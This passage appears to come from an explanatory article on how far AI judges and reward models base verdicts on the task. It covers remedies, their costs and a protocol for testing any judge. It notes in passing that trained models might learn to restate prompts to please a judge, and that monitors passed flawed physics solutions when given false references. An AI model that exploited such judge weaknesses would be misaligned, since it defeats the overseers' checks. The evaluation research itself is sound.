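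A standard 7-billion-parameter model scored an output higher with its own instruction than with another 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. People did so 81.7% of the time. Shen and colleagues then replaced words in the training outputs with synonyms and averaged each score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together, these remedies raised the model's result to only 54.1%.

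The gain is small, but neither remedy was designed specifically to make the model depend on the task, and the model dates from 2023. The measure also understates how well Bradley–Terry models do, because it compares scores across tasks, and any part of a score that depends only on the task adds noise that pulls the result towards 50%. When Shen and colleagues instead compared the two outputs paired with the same instruction, the remedies raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.3%.

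The training objective can matter too, as the larger mismatch penalties of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's rating-trained models suggest.

### The costs of greater dependence

An overseer that rewards outputs for matching the task may reward them for simply repeating it. Wang and colleagues tested an extreme case, a score that directly measures word overlap between the task and the output. Using this score to choose the best of 16 outputs lowered accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval from 54.0% to 52.3%, whereas using FLIP raised it to 62.5%.

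FLIP did not encourage copying in its training experiment. The share of outputs that repeated the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it barely changed, from 34.3% to 35.3%. This is reassuring, but a model trained for longer might still learn that a well-placed restatement helps the judging model guess the instruction.

A second problem is that FLIP's score depends too much on wording. If FLIP's guess is "What is 15% of 80?" and the user wrote "Calculate fifteen percent of eighty", the only shared word is "of", so a perfect guess scores 0.2. This may not matter for choosing among outputs, since all of them are scored against the same wording, but it would distort results judged against a fixed pass mark. Comparing meanings with embeddings has the opposite fault, because it treats "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as similar. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one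 such measure averaged 27.7% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for word overlap.

The remedies don't necessarily make reward models more sensitive to wording. Srivastava and colleagues tested reward models on inputs altered by paraphrasing, irrelevant text and similar changes. In one set of experiments, models scored 60.0% with standard training, 64.7% with borrowed outputs and 67.9% with Crome. Both remedies made the models more robust to rewording, though all three scores were well below those on the unaltered benchmark.

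The third drawback is that an overseer may trust context that is wrong. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) studies models that answer questions, not overseers, but the mechanism could be the same. In training, labels such as quality scores always pointed to the right answer. When the labels later pointed to wrong answers, the models followed them. Models trained with an added instruction to ignore the labels still followed them 99.4% to 99.9% of the time, because the labels were still always right in the training data.

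A judge trained only with correct references and checklists might learn the same trust. This could do serious damage, since the physics monitors passed flawed solutions when given a false reference. Including examples with faulty context in training might help, provided the judge learns to report the conflict rather than silently overrule its instructions.

### A check for any judge

Anyone who can send inputs to a judge can test how much its verdicts depend on the task. The following version of the test needs about 50 tasks, each with one output that the judge should pass.

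1. Write a paraphrase of each task that leaves the output correct.
2. Write a near neighbour by changing one detail so that the output becomes wrong, such as 80 to 90 or "first" to "last".
3. Shuffle the original tasks so that each output also appears beside a random one.
4. Have a person check the paraphrases and neighbours, since a mistake in either would look like a mistake by the judge.
5. Show the judge each output beside all four tasks, several times each, with the same criteria and answer format.

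Three repeats make 600 calls. Where possible, the outputs shouldn't restate their tasks, or the judge can find a mismatch by comparing words. The four pass rates are most useful together, as these invented examples show.

| Own task | Paraphrase | Near neighbour | Random task | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 10% | 2% | The judge uses the details of the task |
| 92% | 90% | 82% | 4% | It notices the topic but misses the detail |
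| 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% | It makes little use of the task |
| 92% | 55% | 50% | 4% | It reacts to wording as much as to meaning |

The drop from the first column to the second is the baseline for judging the others. A near neighbour should lower the pass rate much more than a paraphrase does. With 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a pass rate near 50% is about 14 points either way, so small differences are weak evidence. If the judge passes few outputs even when they are shown with their own tasks, the pass rate has little room to fall, and the user should choose clearer outputs or ask the judge for a numerical score.

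A judge that compares two outputs, A and B, needs a slightly different test. The near neighbour should be a task for which B is the right choice, and the judge should see each pair in both orders. A good judge would choose A when given the original task or its paraphrase, and B when given the near neighbour. Its choices on random tasks show which output it prefers when neither fits, which reveals biases towards length or polish.

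The same four conditions work for a reference answer, but the results have to be interpreted differently. Lee and colleagues found that judges disregarded absurd references more often than plausible false ones. A judge that barely reacts to a random reference may therefore have read and rejected it. Its reaction to a plausible false one better indicates whether it will follow a reference in ordinary use.
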